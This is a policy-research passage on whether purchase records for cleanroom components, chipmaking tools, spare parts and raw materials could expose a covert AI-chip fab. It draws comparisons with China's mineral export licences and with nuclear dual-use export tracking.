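particles per cubic metre = 10^*N* × (0.1 ÷ *D*)^2.08

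where *D* is the smallest particle size counted, in micrometres. Each cubic metre of a class 5 room may contain 100,000 particles of 0.1 micrometres or more, but only about 3,500 of 0.5 micrometres or more. Drug makers fill sterile syringes in class 5 air.

The hall of an advanced fab doesn't need to be much cleaner than that, because modern fabs keep their wafers in sealed carriers and open them only at the machines, inside small enclosures with much purer air. So the grade of filter a company orders doesn't distinguish a chipmaker from a syringe factory.

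Fabs also need very steady floors, since a passing lorry could shift a lithography machine by more than the few nanometres it can tolerate. Builders use thick concrete slabs and often give the most sensitive machines separate foundations.

The fab rinses its wafers between process steps in ultrapure water, which contains so little dissolved salt that it barely conducts electricity (0.055 microsiemens per centimetre). The American standard for water in injectable drugs allows a conductivity of 1.3, about 24 times as much. If each wafer takes 5,000 to 10,000 litres, the example fab would use 170 to 330 cubic metres a day. A large hospital uses roughly that much ordinary water, so the volume alone wouldn't identify the fab.

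Polished steel pipes deliver the process gases, with leak detectors along the pipes because some of the gases are highly poisonous and others catch fire in air. Burners and scrubbers then treat the exhaust. In most large fabs, small vehicles on ceiling rails move the wafers from machine to machine in carriers that hold 25 wafers each.

IAPS estimates that machines make up 70 to 80 per cent of the $10 billion to $20 billion cost of a new fab. That leaves $2 billion to $6 billion for the building and everything else, but this money is spread across many construction trades that also work for other industries.

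### Who else buys the components

| Component | Other buyers | What an order shows |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, wall panels, suits | Drug makers, hospitals, display and battery plants | Someone wants clean air |
| Ultrapure water plant | Display and solar cell makers, some power stations | A plant with very strict water standards |
| Gas cabinets and exhaust treatment | Display, solar cell and LED makers | A plant that uses dangerous gases |
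| Carriers and overhead transport for 300 mm wafers | Wafer suppliers, toolmakers, makers of ordinary chips | Someone handles modern wafers |
| Vacuum pumps and radio-frequency generators | Display and solar cell makers, coating firms, laboratories | Someone runs, repairs or builds vacuum machines |
| Lithography optics, light sources and wafer stages | Toolmakers, repair firms, a few laboratories | Someone repairs or builds lithography machines |

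Filters, panels and suits are general cleanroom goods, so they indicate almost nothing about chipmaking capability. The water plant, gas equipment and wafer transport are more specific to fabs, especially in combination, but a fab for car chips needs them too. The last two rows list precision subsystems, the working parts of chipmaking machines, which vary widely in how much they indicate about capability. For example, radio-frequency generators power the plasma in etching machines, but they do the same in factories that coat window glass.

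A small fab could also do without some of the specialised equipment, such as the overhead transport that carries wafers between machines. If each carrier makes 1,000 trips before its wafers are finished, the example fab, which starts 40 carriers a month, needs about 55 trips an hour. A few technicians with trolleys could manage that. Overhead transport is also easier to replace than its market share suggests. Lin puts Japan's share of wafer handlers at 88 per cent, but notes that the technology is relatively simple and that companies in five other countries, including China, also make it.

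### A filter, a carrier and a laser

The earlier odds formula shows how much the choice of component matters. The table's inputs are all guesses, and it assumes that there is one covert fab and that a buyer is flagged if it has no known product that would explain its order.

| Item | Innocent buyers | Covert fabs flagged | Innocent buyers flagged | Odds after a flag | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
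| Fine air filters | 50,000 | 80% | 5% | 1 to 3,125 | 2,500 |
| Sealed 300 mm carriers | 400 | 60% | 5% | 1 to 33 | 20 |
| Laser for an immersion DUV machine | 100 | 50% | 5% | 1 to 10 | 5 |

For the laser, the calculation is 1/100 × (0.50 ÷ 0.05) = 1/10. Two companies, Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, make nearly all of these lasers. The lasers eye surgeons use to reshape the cornea have the same 193-nanometre wavelength but are much weaker, so the two types are easy to tell apart on an order form.

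The catch rate falls from filters to lasers because a covert fab has better ways to get the rarer items without an order. If wafers spend three months in the example fab, it holds about 3,000 at any time, which fit in 120 carriers. A declared fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month would have about 6,000 carriers in use and could pass on 120 old ones without anyone noticing. A covert fab might take a laser from a scrapped lithography machine. If an order for a laser is flagged, tracing it may lead only to a workshop that repairs machines for declared fabs.

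### Tools as concentrated as lithography

Inspectors might expect to get more from tools that very few companies sell. The Emerging Technology Observatory shades inputs darkest when suppliers from one country hold more than 75 per cent of the market, as they do for lithography and several less familiar tools. The 2024 figures below come from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (CSET, 2025), an analysis by the Georgetown University centre that runs the Observatory. The other figures are Lin's. She dates her data to around 2021, but the documentation for the Observatory's *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset* indicates that most of it was current as of 2019.

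| Tool | What it does | Main suppliers | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, all types | Print patterns | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 2024 |
| Wafer bonders | Join one wafer to another | Austria 83%, Germany 13% | About 2019 |
| Electrochemical coating tools | Plate metal onto the wafer | US 100% | About 2019 |
| Rapid thermal processing tools | Heat the wafer very briefly | US 90% | About 2019 |
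| Physical vapour deposition tools | Lay down vaporised metal | US 86%, China 10% | 2024 |
| Chemical vapour deposition tools | Grow films from gases | US 78%, China 7% | 2024 |

When one or two companies make most of the sales, inspectors can collect most of the records from them, but there are just as many innocent buyers. Practically every fab in the world owns vapour deposition tools. Ion implanters, for which Lin names the United States as the main supplier, are almost as common.

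Wafer bonders would be a poor target for tracking, even though the Austrian company EV Group has 83 per cent of the market. Makers of camera chips and motion sensors use them, and a fab can make an ordinary AI processor without one. LEDinside's *EV Group Highlights Hybrid Bonding, Layer Transfer and Maskless Lithography Technologies* (2026) shows that EV Group advertises its bonders for advanced packaging. Buyers also have more alternatives than EV Group's share suggests. MarketPublishers' *Global Wafer Bonding Equipment Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* lists a dozen other manufacturers, including Shanghai Micro Electronics.

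Atomic layer deposition tools are probably the best machines to track outside lithography. They build up films one layer of atoms at a time, which CSET describes as critical for the most advanced processes. Chinese companies had less than 1 per cent of the market for these tools in 2024. A register would have to exclude the simpler versions that solar cell makers and laboratories buy.

Shares by country can also mislead. Lin counts Mattson Technology among the American makers of rapid thermal processing tools, but a Beijing company bought Mattson in 2016. The Observatory now assigns companies to the country of their ultimate parent, which would lower the American share.

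Chinese toolmakers are also gaining ground in almost everything except lithography. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts China's share of the world market in 2025 at 12.6 per cent for polishing tools, 10.2 per cent for etching and cleaning, 9.8 per cent for deposition and 0.2 per cent for lithography. China's largest gain that year was 2.8 percentage points, in ion implanters. The change was bigger at home, where Chinese-made tools rose from 25 per cent of those installed in the country's fabs in 2024 to about 35 per cent in 2025, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026).

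These statistics could miss the machines that matter most for a covert fab. CSET's figures leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use, and they don't show where any tool went. Machines that a state built for a secret plant would not appear in them.

### Controls on parts

The roughly 340 immersion machines already in China still need parts, which gives outsiders some continuing hold over them.

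In the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department called controls on chipmaking equipment and its parts central to countering China's plans for advanced chips. The controls also cover American goods used to develop chipmaking equipment, so a Chinese toolmaker may need a licence for an item that a Chinese car factory could import without one. US allies have looser rules. American toolmakers can't service advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, testified to Congress that components and servicing from allied countries help those fabs keep their existing machines running.

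The MATCH Act would stop most of this trade. The House bill names SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, and would apply a presumption of denial to spare parts and technical support for all their plants and affiliates (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*). Brown's think tank, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, also wants to restrict replacement components for machines at advanced fabs (Tom's Hardware, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*). An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 calls for aligned controls on equipment and components and a yearly report on chokepoint equipment and facilities.

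ASML's main financial objection is that it would lose the service income described earlier. European governments object to the bill's reach. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise" in early December, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet.

Applied Materials, the largest American chip-equipment maker, argued that equipment it had assembled abroad was no longer American and so fell outside the export rules. The Commerce Department disagreed, and the company paid about $252 million to settle, according to Centre Law Group's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Such disputes are hard to avoid because a machine may contain parts from a dozen countries.

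China has begun to restrict parts suppliers as well. In July 2026 it put Sindlhauser Materials, a German maker of special coatings in ASML's supply chain, on its export control list. *Китай ударил по поставщику ASML в Германии* (2026), published on iXBT, reports that China cited alleged links to Taiwan. The European Union has since discussed a swap in which each side would take one company off its list.

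It is unclear how long the machines would keep running under a ban on parts. The pseudonymous @lithos_graphein (2026) complains in *Lithography War* that officials and the press have ignored this question for the 350 or so advanced lithography machines in China. TrendForce thinks fabs may stockpile parts and hire independent repairers, who may struggle with the proprietary software and the most precise components. Fabs could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running.

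A controlled supply of spare parts would be better for tracking than a ban. A manufacturer could agree to deliver a new laser or lens only in exchange for the worn one, and inspectors could then number and count the parts. An owner who asked for a replacement without returning the old part would have to explain where it went. Under a ban, the same owner would buy from a smuggler without inspectors knowing.

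Licences don't always produce such records either. According to the distributor IBS Electronics, TSMC said its annual American licence for its Nanjing fab lets suppliers deliver controlled items without separate licences. That keeps the fab running smoothly, but officials learn less about individual deliveries unless the licence also requires detailed reports.

### Have orders for parts exposed a hidden fab?

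There seems to be no public case in which orders for parts led investigators to a chip plant they didn't know about. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an intelligence agency might well keep such a discovery secret. But the public cases also mostly involve known plants. Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, found that almost all US enforcement cases in early 2026 over chip exports to China involved shipments to SMIC, whose fabs were already known.

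The Shenzhen prototype is the more worrying example because its builders' orders for parts didn't reveal it. The sellers probably kept records of some of the purchases, but nobody seems to have put those records together in time.

China's growing equipment industry will make this kind of detection harder. *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports, citing an official of the industry's trade association, that dozens of domestic firms are developing or producing equipment for every step of chipmaking. Each has an ordinary commercial reason to buy pumps, generators and precision stages. If these firms raised the number of innocent buyers of a subsystem from 100 to 300, a flag would be only a third as informative. The mergers the industry expects would reverse some of this effect.

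### Several weak signals at one address

A single component is weak evidence of a covert fab, so analysts might look for an address flagged for several. Consider four items that any fab needs: fine filters, an ultrapure water plant, gas cabinets and exhaust treatment. Suppose that all four have the same 50,000 innocent buyers, and that each item's flag catches 80 per cent of covert fabs and 5 per cent of innocent buyers. If the flags were independent, finding all four at one address would multiply the odds that it is a covert fab by 16⁴, or about 65,000. The odds would rise from 1 in 50,000 to slightly better than even, with less than one false alarm expected.

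The flags are not independent, because companies buy these things together when they build a factory. Suppose that 1 per cent of the innocent buyers, or 500 firms, are building display, solar cell or similar plants, and that each flag catches them as often as it catches a covert fab. The chance of all four flags is then 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 for these firms too. About 205 of them would raise every flag, and the odds that an address that raised all four flags was the covert fab would be 1 to 500. Each flag on its own could still have a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, so analysts who tested the flags separately would not notice the problem.

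Adding an item that those other factories don't need would reduce false alarms. Display makers work on sheets of glass, so few would buy carriers for 300 mm wafers. If 2 per cent of the 205 also raised a flag for carriers, about four false alarms would remain. The odds would improve to about 1 to 17, but the covert fab would raise all five flags only a quarter of the time. Those odds are better than filters or carriers give alone, but under the assumptions above, the single flag on lasers gave better odds still and would catch the fab more often.

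Flags can also go up together when a government subsidizes many new electronics plants in the same year, or when a contractor orders equipment for several clients and has it all delivered to one warehouse.

The flags raised by a covert fab are not independent either. A state that knew how to hide one purchase would probably hide the rest the same way, using a separate front company for each item so that no address raised more than one flag. It could disguise the deliveries more easily than the finished plant, because the water and exhaust systems have to stand next to the fab. The combined method would therefore help analysts choose which building sites to examine first, though most sites on their list would turn out to be ordinary factories.

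## China's export licences for gallium, germanium and rare earths

China already asks foreign buyers of several raw materials who they are and what they will make. Its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has required export licences for gallium and germanium since 2023, and for seven of the 17 rare earth metals since April 2025. None of these materials is specific to AI chips. Gallium is used in LEDs and radio chips, germanium in optical fibre and thermal cameras, and rare earths in magnets, turbine coatings and many other products. The licences therefore give some idea of what a government can learn by questioning buyers of ordinary materials, and how much of a burden the questions place on those buyers.

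### How the controls grew

The Chinese commerce ministry's Notice 23 of 2023 took effect on 1 August that year and covered gallium and germanium exports to every country. According to the International Energy Agency's summary, *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control of Items Related to Gallium*, China classed the two metals as "advantageous resources" because it has so much of the world's supply.

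MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) then singled out the United States, banning exports of dual-use goods to American military users and, "in principle", exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer. The ministry also threatened legal action against anyone in a third country who passed such goods on. It published the notice on 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced new controls on chips and chipmaking machines.

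MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025) then extended export licensing to seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. It covers their oxides, many of their alloys and the sputtering targets made from them, which are the solid metals that deposition machines vaporise. If customs officers query a declaration, the goods stay in port until the officers have an answer.

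On 9 October 2025 the ministry issued six more notices. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, and MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), or Notice 70, suspended all six until 10 November 2026. Two days after Notice 70, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025), or Notice 72, suspended the ban on sales to American buyers until 27 November 2026.

When the year ran out, China extended both suspensions rather than reviving or dropping the rules. It extended the first by two months on 9 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, and the second on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The table shows the status of the rules at the start of December. Its descriptions of the October notices come from UDN's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月*.

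| Issued | Notice | What it controls | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 23 | Gallium and germanium, to all countries | In force |
| December 2024 | 46, first clause | Dual-use goods for the US military | In force |
| December 2024 | 46, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; extra checks on graphite | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | 18 | Seven rare earths, to all countries | In force |
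| October 2025 | 55 and 58 | Synthetic diamonds; lithium batteries and graphite anodes | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 | 56 and 57 | Rare earth processing equipment; five more rare earths | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 | 61 | Foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 | 62 | Rare earth technology and help for foreign producers | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

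Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), pointed out that China had temporarily lifted only the restrictions aimed at the United States, and that the general licensing system remained. A German magnet maker applying for dysprosium in 2026 therefore still had to justify its request.

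### The rules of October 2025

MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) is the notice most relevant to chips. It was the first time China had applied export controls to rare earth goods made abroad, according to the law firm Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). The method resembles American rules that cover foreign products with American content.

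A company outside China would have needed a Chinese permit to sell certain magnets, sputtering targets or magnet-bearing parts to another foreign country if

value of controlled Chinese rare earths ÷ value of the item ≥ 0.001

The threshold was 0.1 per cent, but no threshold applied to listed goods made in China or to listed goods that foreign firms made with Chinese rare earth technology.

A threshold based on value catches cheap parts more easily than expensive machines. A motor worth €2,000 would need a permit if its magnets contained €2 worth of Chinese dysprosium. At the average price of €242 million, an EUV machine would have to contain €242,000 worth of the controlled metals to need one. Neodymium, the main rare earth in the strongest magnets, wouldn't count towards the total because it isn't on the list. The notice also refers to "parts, components, and modules", which leaves some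 doubt about whether it covers complete machines. It would probably have applied to many parts until they reached the toolmaker, but not to the finished machines containing them.

To track goods up to that point, every seller would have given the next buyer a Declaration of Compliance stating the percentage of Chinese rare earths by value. A buyer who made something from those goods would have had to pass on a new declaration with it, as long as the share stayed above the threshold. This is close to the chain of custody that Scher and Thiergart list as a separate verification measure.

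The ministry would have sorted applications by end use. It would in principle have refused anything for foreign militaries, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or companies on its control lists, along with subsidiaries in which those companies held at least half the shares. Emergency medical and disaster aid needed no permit, only an email within ten working days of the export. Between these came a group that officials would have judged case by case:

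- research on or production of logic chips at 14 nanometres or below
- research on or production of memory chips with 256 or more layers
- machines, test equipment and materials for making those chips
- research on AI with potential military uses

These categories are based on what a buyer can make, so phone processors and AI processors both fall under the 14 nanometre limit, as would everything the example fab makes. The memory limit is less useful for AI chips, because layer counts that high are found in flash storage. HBM stacks have far fewer layers, so that clause might not have covered a maker of HBM. The last category is so broad that an official could apply it to nearly any large AI laboratory.

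Hardly anyone has had to use these rules. The clauses on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but the ministry suspended them on 7 November. Only the clause on goods made in China took effect, for about four weeks. The rest of this section draws mostly on the older licences, under which officials don't have to tell one grade of chip from another.

### What applicants hand over

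Under Notice 23, an exporter of gallium or germanium must submit the sales contract, a technical description or test report, proof of the end user and end use, a description of the importer and end user, and identity papers for the responsible managers. The application goes through the provincial commerce department to MOFCOM, and exports with a major effect on national security need approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. Customs then checks the licence at the border.

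The Chinese supplier signs the application, but Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm advising European importers of rare earths, says the customer must provide the end-use and technical documents. The firm says incomplete or inaccurate forms are a major cause of delay.

Some forms ask for much more than the official list. *German Firms Hand Over Secrets That China Could Use for Leverage*, a Bloomberg report, cites people who had seen forms that asked for manufacturing diagrams, customer details and photographs showing where the minerals are in the product. Some also asked for annual production over the past three years and a projection for the next three. The Tribune summarises a June 2025 Financial Times report that also mentions production details and private client lists.

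China also makes magnets and the goods that contain them, so a German manufacturer may be describing its product to its competitors' government. In a research paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Sanderson (2026) argues that China wants full control and visibility over certain rare earths, and that it encourages companies to export finished products. If that is right, the customer lists have commercial value even if nobody uses them to identify weapons manufacturers.

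### Delays, refusals and prices

China promises a decision on a licence application within 45 days, which Taylor Wessing says are working days, or nine weeks. Bloomberg reports that a licence lasts six months. A company that wants no gap in its supply therefore has to apply again about four months after receiving a licence.

By September 2025 Chinese authorities had approved only 19 of 141 applications counted by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, a business lobby with 1,600 members, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2025). The true approval rate was probably higher than 13 per cent, because the applications counted seem to have been the ones in trouble. The Chamber's president spoke that month of more than 140 applications that it had "raised" (Fortune, 2025). Small and medium-sized firms were having particular difficulty. The German embassy in Beijing gave China a "white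 list" of urgent cases, which helped bigger companies but also showed Chinese officials which German factories were most in need.

The Chamber surveyed its members again that November. heise's *China* reports that 131 companies took part; 56 were unaffected, and the other 75 answered the remaining questions. Of those 75, 40 per cent (about 30 companies) said approval took longer than the promised 45 days. Porylo, in *China Export Controls Concerning*, adds that 40 per cent had seen delivery times grow by more than two months. Only 11 per cent, or about eight companies, were worried about revealing sensitive intellectual property, though more thought the forms asked for too much.

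A few companies faced very large costs. One expected to pay more than €250 million extra, and another put its additional costs at about a fifth of its global revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Europeans Tally Huge Costs of China’s Controls on Critical Goods* (2025). About a third of the firms planned to buy less from China. MOFCOM replied that it had promptly approved all compliant applications for civilian use, according to a headline in the state-run Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since the ministry decides what counts as compliant.

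The complaints were much the same a year later. Eunews' *US-China truce* (2026) lists three complaints from the Chamber: the ministry and the customs service coordinate badly, applicants who reapply for the same licence get different questions, and some never learn why they were refused.

Yttrium shows how far licensing can distort a market. UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions* cites a Bloomberg figure that China's yttrium oxide exports are about two-fifths of their 2023–2024 average. Japan received 4,000 kilograms in September 2026, compared with 51,000 a year earlier. The price-reporting firm Argus estimated the price at $1.15 million a tonne in Europe, about 125 times the $9,144 in China. Before the controls, the two prices were almost the same.

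That gap encourages smuggling, because a smuggler could gross over $1.1 million on a single tonne. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, MOFCOM justified the October 2025 rules by saying that some foreign entities had passed on controlled Chinese rare earths, directly or after processing, and that these had ended up in military uses. In the firm's account, the ministry didn't name anyone, and it had an interest in making the wider rules look necessary. But if the claim is true, six months of end-use certificates had not kept the material with the buyers who signed for it.

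### Could the forms identify a fab?

Chinese officials could probably learn a good deal about an honest fab's expansion from a file with its name, suppliers, products and three years of planned output. But a covert fab would apply through a front company with a plausible product, and the applicant's side supplies all the paperwork on the official list.

Nobody could tell from the quantities either. Advanced processors contain a little germanium, which fabs add to the silicon to speed up some of the transistors. A wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, and germanium has a density of 5.3 grams per cubic centimetre. If each wafer carries a film 50 nanometres thick, half of it germanium by volume, it holds about 9 milligrams of germanium.

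germanium per wafer ≈ 707 × 0.000005 × 0.5 × 5.3 ≈ 0.009 grams

The example fab would put about 110 grams of germanium on its wafers in a year. Even if it wasted 99 per cent of what it bought, it would need only 11 kilograms, enough for a few dozen large thermal camera lenses. It could also buy the germanium as germane, a gas that Notice 23 doesn't list. Any licence application would then name a gas company.

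Other materials have the same problem. An ordinary silicon processor needs almost no gallium. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching machines with yttrium oxide because it resists plasma, but the buyer on the form would usually be a coating firm or powder maker. Declarations passed from seller to seller might have connected that firm to a fab, but etching machines are so expensive that the yttrium would almost certainly account for less than 0.1 per cent of a machine's value.

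A covert fab in China could also buy Chinese gallium and rare earths without applying for an export licence, so other governments couldn't learn about Chinese factories from the licence files, which only give Beijing information about foreign ones.

Europe has a second set of records. The European Commission's *Monitoring tool for licences application on goods targeted by export restrictions* (2025) is an online platform where importers register their licence requests, customs clearances and any problems. If China and the EU compared their records, as the IAEA does for nuclear shipments, a false entry would have to appear in both sets to go unnoticed. But the Commission built the platform to help companies get licences faster, and a front company would have good reason to avoid it.

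### Leverage and verification

China says that the licences protect its national security and help it meet international obligations such as non-proliferation. When MOFCOM announced the October 2025 rules, its spokesperson said that their scope was limited and that the ministry would make licensing easier, according to SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025). China has kept its ban on sales to the American military while suspending its wider ban on sales to the United States, which lends some support to the official account.

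Critics say China uses the licences as a bargaining tool, and most of the timing supports them. The December 2024 ban came one day after new American chip controls. The October 2025 rules came after Washington extended its own restrictions to more subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, as Realtid's *Glädjebesked för EU* notes. Global Times' *China extends suspension of 24% additional tariff on US imports* describes the November 2026 extension as part of a package with tariffs and port fees, in which the United States also kept its subsidiary rule on hold until 10 January. In October 2026 MOFCOM offered Europe easier rare earth licences and said it hoped Europe would in return help with licences for Chinese buyers of dual-use goods. The Chinese and American suspensions expire on the same day, which the two sides would have no reason to arrange if the risk of military use were the only concern.

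This makes the Chinese case a poor guide to how much a verification scheme would burden buyers. Delays and unexplained refusals give a government leverage by keeping customers anxious, but they wouldn't help inspectors find a covert fab. A scheme that required buyers only to report their purchases, not to get approval, could avoid the nine-week wait and most of the shortages. Buyers would still worry about trade secrets, because inspectors would want much of the same information, but a standard form and an agency with no ties to a magnet industry would reduce that worry.

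China's licensing system is better evidence that buyers will answer intrusive questions. They answered because China could withhold the goods and they had few other suppliers. A scheme that could only ask for information might get much less detailed answers, so it would probably need some power to stop deliveries. The government that held this power could use it in its next tariff dispute. Buyers would also look for suppliers outside the scheme, as European firms are doing now, and the scheme would lose end-use data from every buyer that switched.

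China's export licences provide hardly any evidence of how accurately licensing can identify false end uses. A government seeking leverage can refuse an application without showing that the buyer lied, and it loses little if a harmless lens maker goes without germanium for three months. But an inspector who accused a country of hiding a fab would need to be right. China has published nothing about its licences that indicates how often the end uses stated on the forms were true.

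## Tracking of dual-use purchases for nuclear programmes

The history of nuclear weapons provides better evidence than China's licences of how often a suspicious purchase turns out to be innocent. Governments have looked for secret nuclear programmes for half a century, and official inquiries have examined some of their mistakes.

Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium closely, since every nuclear weapon needs at least one of them. Governments also watch sales of equipment that could help produce these materials, though far less closely, and much of that equipment has other industrial uses.

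### Measuring nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the agency concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting them in a form that will explode is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because they are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

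The IAEA estimates how much material a state needs for one weapon and calls this amount a "significant quantity". It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they can notice a loss before the state has finished a weapon. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss. Baker cites critics who think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half of these amounts.

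Bulk accounting is difficult even for plutonium. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes a year and its balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. By the earlier rule, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is

3.3 × 80 = 264 kilograms

This is enough for 33 weapons by the IAEA's measure. The agency therefore supplements the balance with seals, cameras and checks of the plant's layout. Inspectors can also collect traces of uranium and plutonium by wiping surfaces with a cloth. At three suspected sites in Iran, they found man-made uranium particles that the government struggled to explain.

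### Two lists for exporters

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device after receiving nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven governments that sold such technology met in London to agree on common conditions for selling it. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members. According to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), it has more members than any other multilateral export control regime.

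The group's "trigger list" covers nuclear material and equipment made specially for nuclear work, such as enrichment plants. A country without nuclear weapons can buy these goods only if it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. The separate dual-use list covers goods that could help a secret programme but also have ordinary uses. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives machine tools and lasers as examples. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* counts about 65 items on the dual-use list's first version, from 1992.

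The group describes how it works in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). It has no secretariat or general budget, and its rules are not legally binding. Each government decides on its own licences. When one refuses to license a dual-use export, it notifies the others, which are supposed to consult it before approving such a sale. Since 2004 the guidelines have also included a "catch-all" rule that lets governments stop an unlisted item if they suspect it is for a weapons programme.

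These rules make it harder for a buyer to try one country after another, but a middleman with a clean record can get round them. The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016) describes a man named Cheng, who pleaded guilty in a case over specialist pressure gauges diverted to Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Chipmakers use gauges of this kind in their vacuum machines, so a company that claimed to be supplying a fab would have had a plausible reason to order them.

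*Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) notes that developing countries have long disliked the system. The group acknowledges the complaint that it withholds useful technology from other countries and makes rules without them, but replies that its members have refused listed goods to few parties to the NPT. Countries that buy chipmaking equipment would probably make the same complaint about a register designed by the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

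### What states report to the IAEA

Many states have also signed an Additional Protocol, a supplement to their safeguards agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. The template is the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997). For every export of equipment on an attached list, the exporting state must report the item, the quantity, where the buyer will use it and the export date. If the IAEA asks, the importing state must confirm the details. Inspectors can then ask to visit the place where the equipment should be.

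The reports are slow. States send them every quarter, up to 60 days after the quarter ends, and the importing state has another 60 days to answer. For an item that leaves on the first day of a quarter, the delay could reach

90 + 60 + 60 = 210 days

The example fab would make about 210,000 good processors in seven months. A similar system for chipmaking machines would have to work faster, or at least require notice before shipment.

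The list attached to the Additional Protocol covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, a phrase that recurs in the British government's *Part II Extracts from Annex II to the Additional Protocol*. It does not include ordinary machine tools and pumps. For dual-use goods, the IAEA depends largely on what governments and companies choose to tell it. After the discovery of the Khan network (described below), it set up a small team that analyses nuclear trade and collects reports from companies about suspicious enquiries.

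Purchase records have helped the IAEA test a government's account of a site it already suspected. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the use listed in the shipping papers was filtering acid. After Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, the buyer stopped the deliveries and left the remaining barite uncollected. The IAEA later concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Barite has many innocent buyers, and the orders alone had not led inspectors to the site.

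### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha without finding a violation. Meanwhile, Iraqi buyers were ordering machine tools, special steel and electrical equipment from companies in Western Europe. In 1987 they bought Matrix Churchill, a British toolmaker. Iraq's largest enrichment project separated uranium isotopes with powerful electromagnets, an old method that other countries had abandoned and that export control lists hardly covered.

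According to the NSG's account in the IAEA circular, one NPT member (unnamed, but evidently Iraq) bought dual-use goods outside the controls and used them to build equipment on the trigger list. The Shenzhen team seems to have done much the same when it bought parts to build a lithography machine that ASML couldn't sell it.

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them the right to search undeclared sites. By then, Baker writes, Iraq had nearly made nuclear weapons. Exporting governments had licensed some of the purchases, so they already had part of the evidence in their files. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added its dual-use list in 1992, and the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997.

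### The shipment to Libya

In October 2003, German and Italian authorities acting on American and British intelligence diverted the German-owned cargo ship *BBC China* to the Italian port of Taranto. The ship was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The seller was a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. A Malaysian engineering company had made the parts, apparently believing they were for the oil and gas industry.

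Libya announced two months later that it would give up its weapons programme. It had been talking secretly to Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure was not the only reason. The IAEA had not detected the programme, although Libya was under ordinary safeguards.

This is probably the best-known success in tracking nuclear parts. In 2005, the commission that President George W. Bush had appointed to review American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction credited it to a long effort to penetrate Khan's network. The agencies found the parts by following the sellers, not through trade records. Even then, the searchers overlooked one container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. The Libyans told the IAEA about it themselves.

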